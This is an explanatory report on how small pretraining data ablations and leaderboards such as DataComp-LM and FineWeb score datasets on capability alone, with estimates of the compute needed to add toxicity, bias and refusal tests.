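# Why Pretraining Data Experiments Are Scored on Capability Alone: Costs, Incentives and Proposed Remedies

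## How small training runs are used to compare pretraining datasets

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has archived web pages since 2007. The raw pages are full of menus and advertising, and many are duplicates, so a developer must decide how to extract the text, which pages to discard, how strictly to remove duplicates, and how much code, mathematics and academic writing to add. A data recipe is a full set of these decisions, and it can strongly affect how capable the model is. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) varied the details of the model that filters web pages. The resulting language models, each with 7 billion parameters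 (the numbers that training adjusts), scored from 35% to 44% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

Developers cannot reliably identify the best pretraining dataset by reading samples. The report on *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's web dataset of 15 trillion tokens, says that "high quality" has no clear definition for pretraining text and that a human reader cannot always perceive it in a document. Even papers from the scientific archive arXiv can make small models worse, according to *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's guide to building language models. Training the full-size model on every candidate dataset would settle the question, but one such run may cost millions of dollars. Developers therefore run data ablations, in which they train small models that are identical except for their data and compare the results. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang,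 Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that data teams at the leading AI companies routinely run these experiments and recommend the winning dataset to a separate team that trains the large model.

### One data ablation from start to finish

To test a processing step, the FineWeb team trained two models, one on data with the step applied and one on data without it. Both models had 1.82 billion parameters and the same architecture, tokenizer and batch size, and both were trained on the same number of randomly sampled tokens, about 28 billion in most runs. The team then compared the models' average scores on the same benchmark tasks. Since only the data differed, it attributed the gap between the averages to the processing step.

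Small training runs were most visibly useful in deciding how to remove duplicates. The Hugging Face team first removed them across more than ninety crawls at once, assuming that removing more would always help. A model trained on the result scored hardly better than one trained on data with the duplicates left in. The team then took a single crawl from 2013, which had lost about 90% of its text in the process, and trained one small model on the text that was kept and another on text that was removed. The model trained on the removed text did better. The team then removed duplicates within each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion, and scores rose to match those of RefinedWeb, a strong rival dataset.

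Developers compare datasets at a proxy scale, a model size and token count that vary from team to team. The playbook's standard ablation trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which takes about a day and a half on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Hugging Face ran more than a hundred ablations while developing SmolLM3, a model of only 3 billion parameters, and its rule was to change one thing at a time.

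Some developers have automated the comparison. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes how its developers set the proportions of web text, code, academic papers and other sources. They trained a swarm of models with 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens from a different random mixture, using roughly five times as many models as there were data sources. They scored each model on a set of tasks, fitted a regression for each task to predict the score from the mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. Because the search optimises this average, a property of the model that is not included in it can affect the chosen mixture only by accident.

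### Base models and two ways of scoring them

The models in a data ablation are base models, which have only been pretrained. A base model continues the text it is given. If someone types in a question about a broken router, the model may answer it or may produce more questions about routers, because web pages contain lists of questions as well as answers. Post-training comes afterwards and teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and behave as its developer intends. The chatbots that most people know are post-trained models.

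The two stages have become somewhat less distinct. *Olmo 3* adds examples of instructions and worked reasoning late in the training of the base model, but keeps them out of the main pretraining stage, partly because they change benchmark scores so much that they could confound ablations of other data sources.

What a model has been through determines how an evaluator can test it. Likelihood scoring grades a model by the probability it gives to fixed answers. Take the unfinished sentence "A plant gets its energy from", with two possible endings, "sunlight" and "soil". The evaluator feeds in each ending and reads off the model's probability for it. Suppose the logarithms of the two probabilities come to −2.4 for "sunlight" and −2.0 for "soil". Longer strings tend to collect lower probabilities simply because they are longer, so evaluators commonly divide by the number of characters:

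$$\frac{-2.4}{8} = -0.30 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{-2.0}{4} = -0.50$$

"Sunlight" has the higher value and the model gets the point, without having written a word.

Generation scoring grades text that the model writes. For example, an evaluator might give the model the request "Explain how to open a locked car without the key" and have a second model, called a judge model, label the reply as help or refusal. For a mathematics problem, a simple program can compare the final number with the correct one.

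Likelihood scoring suits base models because pretraining trains them to assign probabilities to the next token. The model does not have to follow instructions or write a sensible reply. Likelihood scoring is also more sensitive, because a small model that could never write out a correct answer may still give it more probability than the wrong ones, and the size of that difference varies with the training dataset. Free-form generation requires so much latent knowledge that Hugging Face considers it usually too hard to be useful in short pretraining ablations. Even the multiple-choice format, in which the prompt lists options A to D and the model must choose a letter, gives a weak signal early in training. The playbook's small ablations therefore use the cloze format of the plant example, where the prompt does not show the options. After post-training, generation becomes the main format, because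 evaluators then want to know whether the model gives useful replies.

Alternatively, people could rate the outputs of the competing models. The FineWeb team thought this would arguably give the most reliable picture of real use, but rejected it for ablations because it is slow and expensive and often requires instruction tuning first.

### Why developers trust the small runs

A ranking of small models is useful only if it holds for full-size models. Evidence on this was hard to get for a long time, because a developer who trains one large model on the winning recipe never finds out how the losing recipes would have done. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of curating data and found an encouraging correlation of 0.885 between scores at about 400 million parameters and scores at 7 billion.

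The fullest test so far is *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which compared 25 data recipes, including well-known public datasets and variants with different filtering, duplicate removal and mixing. For each recipe, the team trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, using three random seeds per size, for a total of 1,050 models. The seed sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. Every model was trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, or 100 billion tokens for the largest. The project used about 820,000 hours of H100 time, and the team released all the models so that others can run new evaluations without repeating the pretraining.

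Their measure of success is decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs for which the small experiment picks the same winner as the large one. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of all pairs of recipes $(A, B)$. Write $y_A$ and $y_B$ for the scores of the large models, averaged over the three seeds, and $\hat{y}_A$ and $\hat{y}_B$ for the scores that the small experiment predicts. Then

$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{(A,B) \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{I}\big(\operatorname{sign}(\hat{y}_A - \hat{y}_B) = \operatorname{sign}(y_A - y_B)\big)$$

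where $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the two signs agree and 0 if they do not. Twenty-five recipes make 300 pairs, and coin-tossing would get about half of them right. Ranking the recipes by the scores of models with 150 million parameters got about 80% right, or some 240 pairs. By the usual estimate of training compute (six times parameters times tokens), a run of that size needs about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run. The measure is blunt in one respect: a mistake between two nearly equal recipes counts as much as a mistake between the best and the worst.

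Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a curve through results at several small sizes and extrapolating it to the large one. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the recipes at a single small size. In principle, extrapolation should have an advantage, because it can predict that one recipe will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at one size cannot.

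The choice of score made a larger difference. The average probability that small models gave the correct answer usually predicted the large models' accuracy at least as well as the small models' own accuracy did. With such likelihood measures, several benchmarks, including MMLU and two programming tests, became more than 80% predictable from 0.01% of the target compute. Predictions for two mathematics benchmarks stayed close to chance whichever score the team used on the small models. The ten tasks in the main average also differed widely in predictability. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, was predictable from tiny runs, while BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was barely predictable at any size below the target. These differences seem to depend on how widely a task's scores vary between recipes and how much they vary between seeds. *Signal and Noise* (2025), drawing on 30 benchmarks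 and 375 models, likewise found that benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio are more reliable for decisions at small scale.

Later work on the same collection of models has further reduced the compute needed to compare datasets. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) ranks the 25 datasets using models with fewer than 100 million parameters. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) run small models over worked solutions written by a stronger model. They measure how often the solution's next token is among the small model's five most likely predictions, giving common tokens more weight. This method achieves a decision accuracy above 0.85 with about one hundred-thousandth of the target compute, and the small model doesn't have to generate any text. Ranking by ordinary benchmark accuracy needs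 more than a tenth of the target compute to do as well. This comparison slightly overstates the new measure's advantage, because it was the best of eighty that the team tried on these data.

The most serious challenge to the practice comes from Wang and colleagues, who point out that ablations give every recipe identical training settings to make the comparison fair, whereas the team that trains the final model tunes the settings to its dataset. They find that the most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. When they compared a public dataset with a more strictly deduplicated version of itself, the original won at one common learning rate and lost at a slightly higher one. Over 23 recipes, with large models tuned separately for each, the rank correlation between small and large models stayed below 0.75 when the small models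 were trained at standard learning rates, but rose above 0.92 at much lower rates. Their criticism also applies to *DataDecide*, whose large models used fixed settings, so the 80% may overstate how well small runs predict tuned models. They propose a simple fix, which is to train the small models at a learning rate ten to a hundred times smaller than usual, and their evidence suggests that the basic method still works with this change.

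Dataset rankings from small runs held up in larger ones for the outcomes these teams measured. Predictability varies a lot even among multiple-choice tasks, so the 80% figure may not apply to other kinds of outcomes or to models far larger than 1 billion parameters.

### The outcomes that the rankings omit

A safety outcome is a measured property of the trained model that relates to harm. Toxic output is insulting, hateful or threatening text, which a model may produce even after a harmless prompt. Bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes groups of people. Hazardous knowledge is information that would help someone do serious damage, for instance with a pathogen or a cyberattack. Compliance with harmful requests is a model's tendency to give help it should refuse.

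The scores described above include none of these. The ten tasks behind the *DataDecide* rankings test knowledge, reasoning and common sense. The benchmark suite for the base models of *Olmo 3* covers science questions, other multiple-choice questions, generative question answering, mathematics, code, and filling gaps in code. The Olmo 3 developers did act on some concerns about harm when they built the recipe, blocking adult websites and removing academic PDFs that contained sensitive personal information. But the average score that then determined the mixture did not include toxicity, bias or any other safety outcome.

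Magnusson and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that decisions about pretraining data heavily affect what models do, and they call for research into the biases that selection methods may introduce. One possible reason these rankings still use capability alone is the cost of adding safety tests to hundreds of small experiments. Other possible reasons are that developers have no agreed definition of a safe dataset to score against, and that competition rewards capability and gives little credit for anything else.

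## What data-curation leaderboards count and what they leave out

DataComp-LM (DCLM) turned the data ablation into a public contest. Li and colleagues built it because published claims about rival datasets were hard to compare. Researchers had used different architectures, training settings and amounts of compute, any of which could explain a better score. DCLM fixes everything except the data. A participant picks one of five scales, with models from about 400 million to 7 billion parameters, builds a dataset, trains a model on it with the supplied code, runs the supplied evaluation and submits the results to a leaderboard.

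The contest has two tracks. In the filtering track, every participant at a given scale starts from the same random sample of a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and decides which text to keep. Participants may use models trained on outside data to judge or rewrite pages, but not to add outside text. In the mixing track, they may combine any freely available sources, such as Wikipedia, the programming forum Stack Overflow or a web crawl of their own. Entries in both tracks go through the same evaluation suite.

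### How DCLM scores a dataset

The suite has 53 tasks, all suitable for base models, and it yields three headline numbers. One is accuracy on MMLU, with five solved questions in the prompt ahead of each new one. The other two, CORE and EXTENDED, are averages of "centered accuracy", which corrects for guessing. If $a$ is a model's accuracy on a task and $r$ is the accuracy that random guessing would achieve, then

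$$\text{centered accuracy} = \frac{a - r}{1 - r}$$

The correction rescales accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. Without it, the average would combine accuracies that aren't comparable. An accuracy of 55% becomes 0.10 on yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets 50%, and 0.40 on questions with four options, where guessing gets 25%.

CORE covers 22 tasks that give a low-variance signal even for small models. They include school science questions, common-sense puzzles, reading comprehension, *Jeopardy!* questions and small symbolic exercises such as completing a sequence of brackets. EXTENDED covers all 53 tasks, adding mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

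The MMLU score is useful only at the larger scales, because DCLM's evaluation code has the model choose among the letters A to D. Under that code, all the models with about 1 billion parameters scored around 25%, which is chance, while LightEval, the framework the FineWeb team used, scored the full answers and produced results above chance. DCLM's code separated larger models more clearly, scoring Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B from 56% to 62%, while LightEval placed them within one percentage point of each other.

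### The bias and privacy tasks inside EXTENDED

Four of DCLM's 53 tasks concern bias or personal data, so it is not quite a capability-only benchmark. One is BBQ, a multiple-choice test for bias along nine social dimensions. Two come from Winogender, which tests whether a model's understanding of a sentence depends on the gender of a pronoun. The fourth tests whether a model can detect personal data, such as usernames and email addresses, in text. All four count towards EXTENDED, but none are included in CORE.

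DCLM averages accuracy on these tasks as it does on any other, which discards much of the information they could provide. Winogender is the clearest case. One example is "The mechanic called the customer because she had finished the repair." A model that works out who "she" is should do equally well when the sentence has "he" instead, so a gap between the two versions indicates bias. DCLM scores the male and female versions as separate tasks and averages them, so a model with 70% on one and 50% on the other adds as much to EXTENDED as a model with 60% on both.

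Accuracy on BBQ has a similar weakness, since a wrong answer that follows a stereotype scores the same as one that contradicts it. The personal-data task measures skill at spotting personal data such as email addresses, which could help to remove them from a document or to harvest them. The score does not show whether a model will reveal personal data from its own training text.

The four tasks also carry little weight. Suppose that a change of dataset lowers a model's accuracy on BBQ from 60% to 50%. Each BBQ question has three possible answers, so chance is one third, and the centered accuracies before and after are

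$$\frac{0.60 - 1/3}{1 - 1/3} = 0.40 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.50 - 1/3}{1 - 1/3} = 0.25$$

EXTENDED is an equally weighted average of 53 tasks, so the fall of 0.15 on one task lowers it by 0.15/53, or about 0.28 points on a scale of 100. If the other 52 tasks all had four options, an extra 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on each would cancel the loss.

Whether a loss of 0.28 points matters depends on how close the competing scores are. When Li and colleagues compared model-based filters for web pages, using language models of about 1 billion parameters, the best filter scored 15.4 on EXTENDED and the runner-up 15.0. The best filter would have stayed first even with this loss on BBQ. Further down the table, two methods scored 14.7 and 14.6, and the same loss would have dropped the higher-scoring one below the other.

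In practice, EXTENDED had less influence than the other two headline numbers. The winning filter was a simple text classifier, trained to recognise pages that resemble instruction data and popular answers on a Reddit forum for plain explanations. Li and colleagues tested variants of it with 7-billion-parameter models:

| Variant of the filter | CORE | MMLU | EXTENDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the top 10% of pages, looks at single words and word pairs (chosen) | 41.0 | 29.2 | 21.4 |
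| Keeps the top 15% of pages | 39.8 | 27.2 | 21.5 |
| Looks at single words only | 40.0 | 28.3 | 22.1 |

Both alternatives did better than the chosen filter on EXTENDED and worse on CORE and MMLU. The classifier based on single words led on EXTENDED by 0.7 points, two and a half times the amount that the hypothetical fall on BBQ would have taken off that score. These gaps may partly be noise, and nothing suggests that the bias tasks caused them. But they show that a warning that appeared only in EXTENDED would have been easy to override.

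Li and colleagues do not present the four tasks as a safety evaluation. In their limitations section, they list fairness, multilinguality and safety among the important dimensions that the suite does not yet cover, and they suggest toxicity and privacy filtering for future work. They list fairness as missing even though the suite already includes BBQ and Winogender, which suggests that they also thought these tasks were too limited to count as covering it.

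### Filtering for "performance" and for other purposes

DCLM leaves out some goals of data curation because of how it defines its subject. Li and colleagues divide curation methods into those meant to improve performance and those with "non-performance" goals. The first group covers language detection, quality filtering, duplicate removal, mixing and synthetic data. The second covers removing toxic text, private information, copyrighted material, text whose owners have opted out, and benchmark questions. Li and colleagues describe the second group as less relevant to their work, though important in real curation pipelines.

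On a leaderboard built around this division, a filter that makes the model less toxic but leaves its capability scores unchanged earns no credit, and if it lowers the CORE score by half a point, it counts against the entry. DCLM-Baseline, the dataset the project produced, reflects these priorities. Its developers filtered out some malicious web addresses but gave personal and sensitive content no special treatment, because they wanted to keep the data representative of the raw web.

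One filter in the comparison, AskLLM, did take harm into account. It uses a language model to judge whether each document is suitable for pretraining. Li and colleagues showed a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model up to 1,024 tokens of each document and gave it four criteria: good structure, useful information, examples of open-ended tasks such as letters and poems, and no harmful content. They told the model to answer "yes" if the document met most of the criteria, and used the probability of "yes" as the document's score. A well-written, informative page of harmful instructions could therefore pass by meeting the other three criteria.

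Li and colleagues tested AskLLM by training a model on the pages it selected and reporting CORE and EXTENDED scores. The model scored 28.6 on CORE, compared with 27.5 for a baseline that used only rule-based filters and 30.2 for the winning classifier. They reasonably decided not to pursue AskLLM at larger scales, because it was expensive and did worse than the classifier. But the comparison did not show whether AskLLM produced a less toxic or less biased model, a benefit its fourth criterion might have brought.

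### How the FineWeb team chose its tests

FineWeb is a dataset rather than a leaderboard, but its evaluation shows how safety can be left out without anyone deciding to exclude it. Hugging Face describes the benchmarks used in its ablations as "early-signal" tasks, meaning that small models already show differences on them after a short training run. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) gives three criteria for choosing them: scores should vary little between models trained on different random samples of the same dataset, scores should rise steadily or almost steadily during training, and models of the ablation size should score above chance.

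The eight benchmarks on the final list test knowledge and common sense: MMLU, the science questions of ARC, HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SIQA and WinoGrande. Capping each at 1,000 questions kept the evaluation of a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) under five minutes on eight GPUs.

Together the criteria favour capability tests, although none of them concerns subject matter and each is sensible for detecting small differences between datasets. Models usually gain knowledge as training proceeds, so their accuracy rises. Toxic output could fall, stay level or increase as a model becomes more fluent, and a toxicity rate has no obvious equivalent of chance accuracy. A toxicity test could therefore fail the criteria even if it measured something important. A multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge is more likely to meet them, because its scores should rise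 with training like those of any other exam. The developer would then have to count a high score against the dataset, which a plain average of accuracies does not do.

The need for reliable signal at small scales may also explain why CORE has no bias tasks, since Li and colleagues selected its tasks on that basis. They do not say whether BBQ and Winogender failed to meet this criterion.

Penedo and colleagues examined bias in the text of the finished datasets, but not in the models. They picked terms for gender, religion and age, and collected the documents in which each term appears. They gave every accompanying word a TF-IDF weight, which is high for words that are frequent in those documents and rare elsewhere. They then compared that weight with the word's average weight across the related terms. In FineWeb, "dating" had a weight of 0.212 in documents containing "jewish" and 0.192 in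 those containing "christian", but only 0.009 in those containing "atheist". The words "man" and "christian" were overrepresented in the dataset as a whole. In FineWeb-Edu, a subset that a classifier selected for educational value, the associations had less to do with intimacy. For example, "man" was associated with "king" and "woman" with "pregnancy". They concluded that the biases were not strong overall.

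This bias analysis takes little compute, since it requires no training or evaluation of models, and it gives users of the dataset a specific warning. It cannot replace a measured safety outcome, because it describes word associations in the text a model will read and does not test how they affect what the model writes. It also played no part in choosing the recipe. The ablations had already determined the filters by average benchmark score, and the analysis was done on the resulting datasets.

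Penedo and colleagues also report a measurement that is closer to model behaviour. They took checkpoints of models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu and measured their perplexity, or how poorly they predict a text, on collections from many parts of the internet. The FineWeb model generally had lower perplexity on broad web text and on 4chan, Gab and the "manosphere", forums known for abusive content. The FineWeb-Edu model tended to do better on Wikipedia, academic papers and code. The paper presents these results as evidence of how well each dataset covers different domains. A safety researcher might read them differently, since a model that predicts abusive posts more accurately has learned more about how people write them. Low perplexity on 4chan does not mean that a model will produce abuse after an ordinary prompt, and a model that must recognise abuse may even benefit from having learned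 how it is written. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary ablation models can provide information relevant to safety with little extra work, if someone decides in advance how to interpret the results.

Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation was "by necessity" limited to academic benchmarks. To reduce harm, they also removed adult websites with a blocklist and anonymised email addresses and public IP addresses before releasing the data, though no score required these steps.

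### Data ablations in recent model releases

Recent open releases suggest that the omissions in DCLM and FineWeb, which date from 2024, have persisted. Olmo 3 describes choosing a data mixture by searching for the best predicted average over capability tasks, and two reports from late 2026 describe similar selection rules.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest with 375 billion parameters. The K2 team chose its data mix by predicting benchmark scores at the scale of the final run, instead of reading them directly from small ablations. This led to a large share of web text. During mid-training, the stage between pretraining and post-training, the team tracked the models with ten metrics covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. It tested safety at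 the end of development, with separate evaluations of the models as chatbots and as agents that use tools.

The K2 team has released 380 checkpoints, so outsiders could study how safety outcomes change with model size and during training. The collection is less suited to comparing datasets, because four of the six models share the same pretraining corpus.

Reflection, the company behind a 501-billion-parameter open model called Beam, relies mainly on a different measure. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its researchers test every proposed change to the pretraining data on a "ladder" of models of increasing size and look at validation loss, the model's average error in predicting held-out text. They first fit a curve to the results of the existing recipe,

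$$L_{\text{base}}(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $b$ is negative and $c$ is the loss that would remain however much compute they used. If a new recipe reaches loss $L$ with compute $C$, they work out how much compute the old recipe would have needed for the same loss and divide it by $C$:

$$\text{compute efficiency} = \frac{1}{C}\left(\frac{L - c}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

A value of 1.35, for example, means that the old recipe would have needed 35% more compute. Reflection reports this figure for its web-quality classifier compared with DCLM's on general web text. It regards changes of 5% or less as indistinguishable from noise. It accepts a change only if it reliably improves compute efficiency across model sizes without harming training stability or "downstream evaluations".

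The rule includes no safety outcome, and validation loss may be an even poorer guide to safety than a benchmark average, because a model lowers its loss by predicting text as people wrote it. If the held-out web pages include abuse or dangerous instructions, removing such material from the training data will tend to raise the loss on those pages and make the filter look wasteful. How much this matters depends on how common such pages are in Reflection's validation sets.

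Reflection filtered harmful content and personal information out of Beam's pretraining data. It also built a small set of difficult documents, including well-written pages on taboo subjects, to test its quality classifiers. But it judged the classifiers mainly by the compute efficiency of models trained on the data they selected.

Beam's published safety results are for the finished model, which refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. The model had extensive safety training before these tests, so the results can't be used to tell whether another pretraining dataset would have given a safer starting point. Reflection periodically combines the accepted changes, trains a larger model and collects feedback on how the new pretraining recipe affects later stages of training. That feedback could include safety results from post-training, which could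 then inform data decisions, but each result would reflect all the combined changes at once.

These examples come from unusually open developers. Penedo and colleagues note that companies often treat their curation methods as trade secrets, so a closed laboratory may score its data ablations on safety without anyone outside knowing.

### A leaderboard with a toxicity track

At least one public leaderboard on training data includes safety. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for data attribution, which estimates how much each training example influenced a model's output. It covers selecting training data, tracing facts to their sources, and filtering out toxic or biased examples.

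For the toxicity track, Jiao and colleagues hide fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. The unsafe examples come from existing collections of toxic chats and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. An attribution method receives the combined training set, a separate reference set of unsafe examples and a model, and scores every training example for its influence on the unsafe behaviour. The benchmark counts how many of the highest-scoring examples are unsafe. Jiao and colleagues also confirmed that models trained with the hidden examples behaved unsafely more often than models trained on the harmless conversations alone.

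A harder version adds examples in which someone makes a toxic request and the assistant refuses. Developers include such refusals on purpose to make models safer, so a filter that removed them would do harm. The refusals look much like the unsafe examples, and attribution methods performed substantially worse when they were present. A safety score that counts toxic words in a dataset can mislead for a similar reason, because a low count can also mean that the refusals are missing.

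DATE-LM's toxicity track, however, ranks methods for finding bad examples, not datasets by the safety of the models they produce. Its training examples are conversations, the kind of data developers use in post-training. DATE-LM covers pretraining data in its selection track, where each method chooses text from FineWeb and a model continues training on that text for 200 steps. Jiao and colleagues then score the model on seven capability tasks: SciQ, the easy and challenge sets of ARC, OpenBookQA, BoolQ, HellaSwag and PIQA.

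## How much compute a safety evaluation adds to each experiment

Of the possible reasons for scoring experiments on capability alone, the compute that safety tests add is the easiest to check, because the check is mostly arithmetic. A team that runs hundreds of data ablations has to run every extra test hundreds of times, so the important figure is the test's compute relative to that of the training run it follows. Some safety tests use a few hundredths of a percent of the training compute, while others use more compute than the training run itself.

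### What a training run costs

When a language model processes a token, it performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its parameters. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations as processing the token. A model with $N$ parameters therefore needs about $2N$ operations to process a token and $6N$ to train on one, so pretraining on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations. Both estimates omit the part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the text, but they are close enough for comparing compute requirements.

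*Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting benchmark questions in training data, estimates that a model with 1.4 billion parameters can process 4,000 items of about 200 tokens each in under a minute on a consumer GPU. Training a model less than a third of that size on 200 million more tokens would take much longer, about five hours.

DCLM's five scales make a convenient price list, since Li and colleagues publish the operations and the H100 hours for each:

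| Scale | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | H100 hours | Price at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 412 million | 8.2 billion | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 26 | $65 |
| 1B-1x | 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 240 | $600 |
| 3B-1x | 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 9.4 × 10²⁰ | 740 | $1,850 |
| 7B-1x | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 3,700 | $9,250 |
| 7B-2x | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 1.1 × 10²² | 7,300 | $18,250 |

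The multiplier in each name shows the amount of training text, with 1x meaning 20 tokens per parameter. The hourly price comes from Hugging Face's 2026 article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*.

### A cost model for safety tests

Suppose a team adds safety tests to one ablation. Let $R$ be the number of tokens the model reads for likelihood scoring, and $G$ the number it reads and writes when it generates replies. A judge model with $J$ parameters reads $Q$ tokens. The team tests $K$ checkpoints, and before testing it may also post-train the model on $P$ tokens. As a share of the compute for pretraining, all this adds

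$$\frac{P}{D} + K\left(\frac{R+G}{3D} + \frac{JQ}{3ND}\right)$$

The 3 appears in the formula because reading text takes a third as many operations as training on it. The formula counts post-training once, so a team post-training every checkpoint would also have to multiply $P$ by $K$. It doesn't cover repeating the experiment with more seeds, because each new seed requires another complete training run.

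Take the smallest scale, 400M-1x, and a likelihood-scored test with 10,000 questions and four options each. The model reads each question four times, once with each option. At 200 tokens per reading that makes 8 million tokens, and the added share is

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{6}}{3 \times 8.2 \times 10^{9}} \approx 0.03\%$$

The fraction of compute that a safety evaluation adds to a training run does not depend on the size of the model. A test of this kind could cover hazardous knowledge or bias, and it would add less than a minute to a 26-hour run.

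Now suppose the model writes a reply to each of 10,000 prompts and a judge with 8 billion parameters labels the replies. If a prompt and its reply come to 400 tokens, the writing adds about 0.02%. The judge also has to read its instructions, which brings its input to, say, 650 tokens per reply:

$$\frac{(8 \times 10^{9}) \times (6.5 \times 10^{6})}{3 \times (4.12 \times 10^{8}) \times (8.2 \times 10^{9})} \approx 0.5\%$$

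Judging the replies takes far more compute than generating them because the judge has about twenty times as many parameters as the model it is judging. Half a percent of the experiment's compute is still small, but the judge adds 13% if the team samples 25 replies per prompt, as it might to catch behaviour that appears only occasionally.

To test refusal, the team would have to post-train the model first, and doing so on 500 million tokens would add 6% at this scale. The same additions look very different at the largest scale:

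| Addition | Share of training at 400M-1x | Share of training at 7B-2x |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood scoring, 10,000 four-option questions | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| Writing 10,000 replies | 0.02% | 0.0005% |
| Judging 10,000 replies with an 8B judge | 0.5% | 0.0009% |
| Judging 250,000 replies with an 8B judge | 13% | 0.02% |
| Post-training on 500 million tokens | 6% | 0.2% |

Safety evaluation compute shrinks relative to training compute as the training run grows, because the test stays the same size. Going from 400M-1x to 7B-2x multiplies the training tokens by 34, so the shares for likelihood scoring, writing and post-training fall by the same factor. The judge's share falls by a factor of more than 500, because the model under test also grows while the judge stays the same size.

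These estimates are sensitive to the size of the judge and the amount of post-training. A judge with 70 billion parameters would use nearly nine times as much compute, which at the smallest scale is 4.5% of pretraining compute for 10,000 replies and 112% for 250,000. Post-training can also use far more than 500 million tokens. For their finished 7-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues assembled an instruction-tuning set of about 8 billion tokens and trained on it for ten passes. Those 80 billion tokens were about 3% of the 2.5 trillion the model had already been trained on. At 400M-1x, a single pass through the same set would nearly double the experiment's compute, and ten passes would take almost ten times as much compute as pretraining. Even this recipe didn't include the alignment training that usually teaches a model to refuse, which Li and colleagues left for future work.

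### Why generation takes longer than the operation count suggests

Operation counts are a fair guide to how long a model takes to read a text, because a GPU can process all the tokens at once. They underestimate how long it takes to write one, because the model produces tokens one after another and the GPU must fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token. The arithmetic units are idle for much of that time. Generating many replies in parallel helps, since one fetch then serves all of them, but writing still takes longer than reading for the same number of operations.

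*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports timings that show how large the effect is. Pythia models answered school mathematics problems in batches of 128 replies on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. A batch took about 4 seconds with the 14-million-parameter model and about 7 seconds with the 410-million-parameter model, although the larger model performs 29 times as many operations per token. The 6.9-billion-parameter model took 25 seconds.

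If replies to safety prompts are about as long as these solutions, a 410-million-parameter model would need about 9 minutes of A100 time to write 10,000 of them and 3.8 hours to write 250,000. By the operation count, writing 250,000 should take only about 6 minutes at the speed DCLM trains its smallest models. The A100 is an older processor, but that explains less than half of the difference. The timings may also understate how long the safety replies would take, because Schaeffer and colleagues sampled the same problem 128 times at once and so could process its prompt just once.

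Judging takes less time than writing the replies, since the judge mostly reads and then writes a short label. If it reads at the speed at which DCLM trains 7-billion-parameter models, it needs about 4 minutes for 10,000 replies and 1.7 hours for 250,000. With one reply per prompt, writing and judging together take roughly 13 minutes of GPU time, or about half a dollar. With 25 replies per prompt, they take 5.5 hours, about a fifth of the time for a 400M-1x training run. At 7B-2x, evaluating 25 replies per prompt takes about 15 hours, compared with 7,300 for the training run.

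### What large evaluations have actually cost

Published evaluation costs are often much higher than these estimates. The best-known early example is HELM, a Stanford benchmark that measured bias and toxicity alongside accuracy. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, tested 30 models on 42 scenarios, using 17.4 million queries and 12.2 billion tokens. They paid $38,001 in fees for the commercial models and used about 19,500 GPU hours for the open ones. Hugging Face puts the total at roughly $100,000, and the compute for a single open model at between 540 and 4,200 GPU hours.

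HELM needed so much compute mainly because the models it tested were large. BLOOM and OPT, at the top of that range, have about 175 billion parameters each. HELM averages about 400 million tokens per model, and processing that many with a 412-million-parameter model would take about 1.6% of the compute of a 400M-1x training run. Tests that require generation would take longer to run than this percentage suggests, but a suite as broad as HELM would still be feasible for a small ablation.

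According to Hugging Face's article, Perlitz and colleagues later cut HELM's compute by a factor of 100 to 200 and still got nearly the same ranking of models. The saving may be smaller for data ablations, because the models are much more alike than HELM's 30 were and a small sample of questions may not distinguish them.

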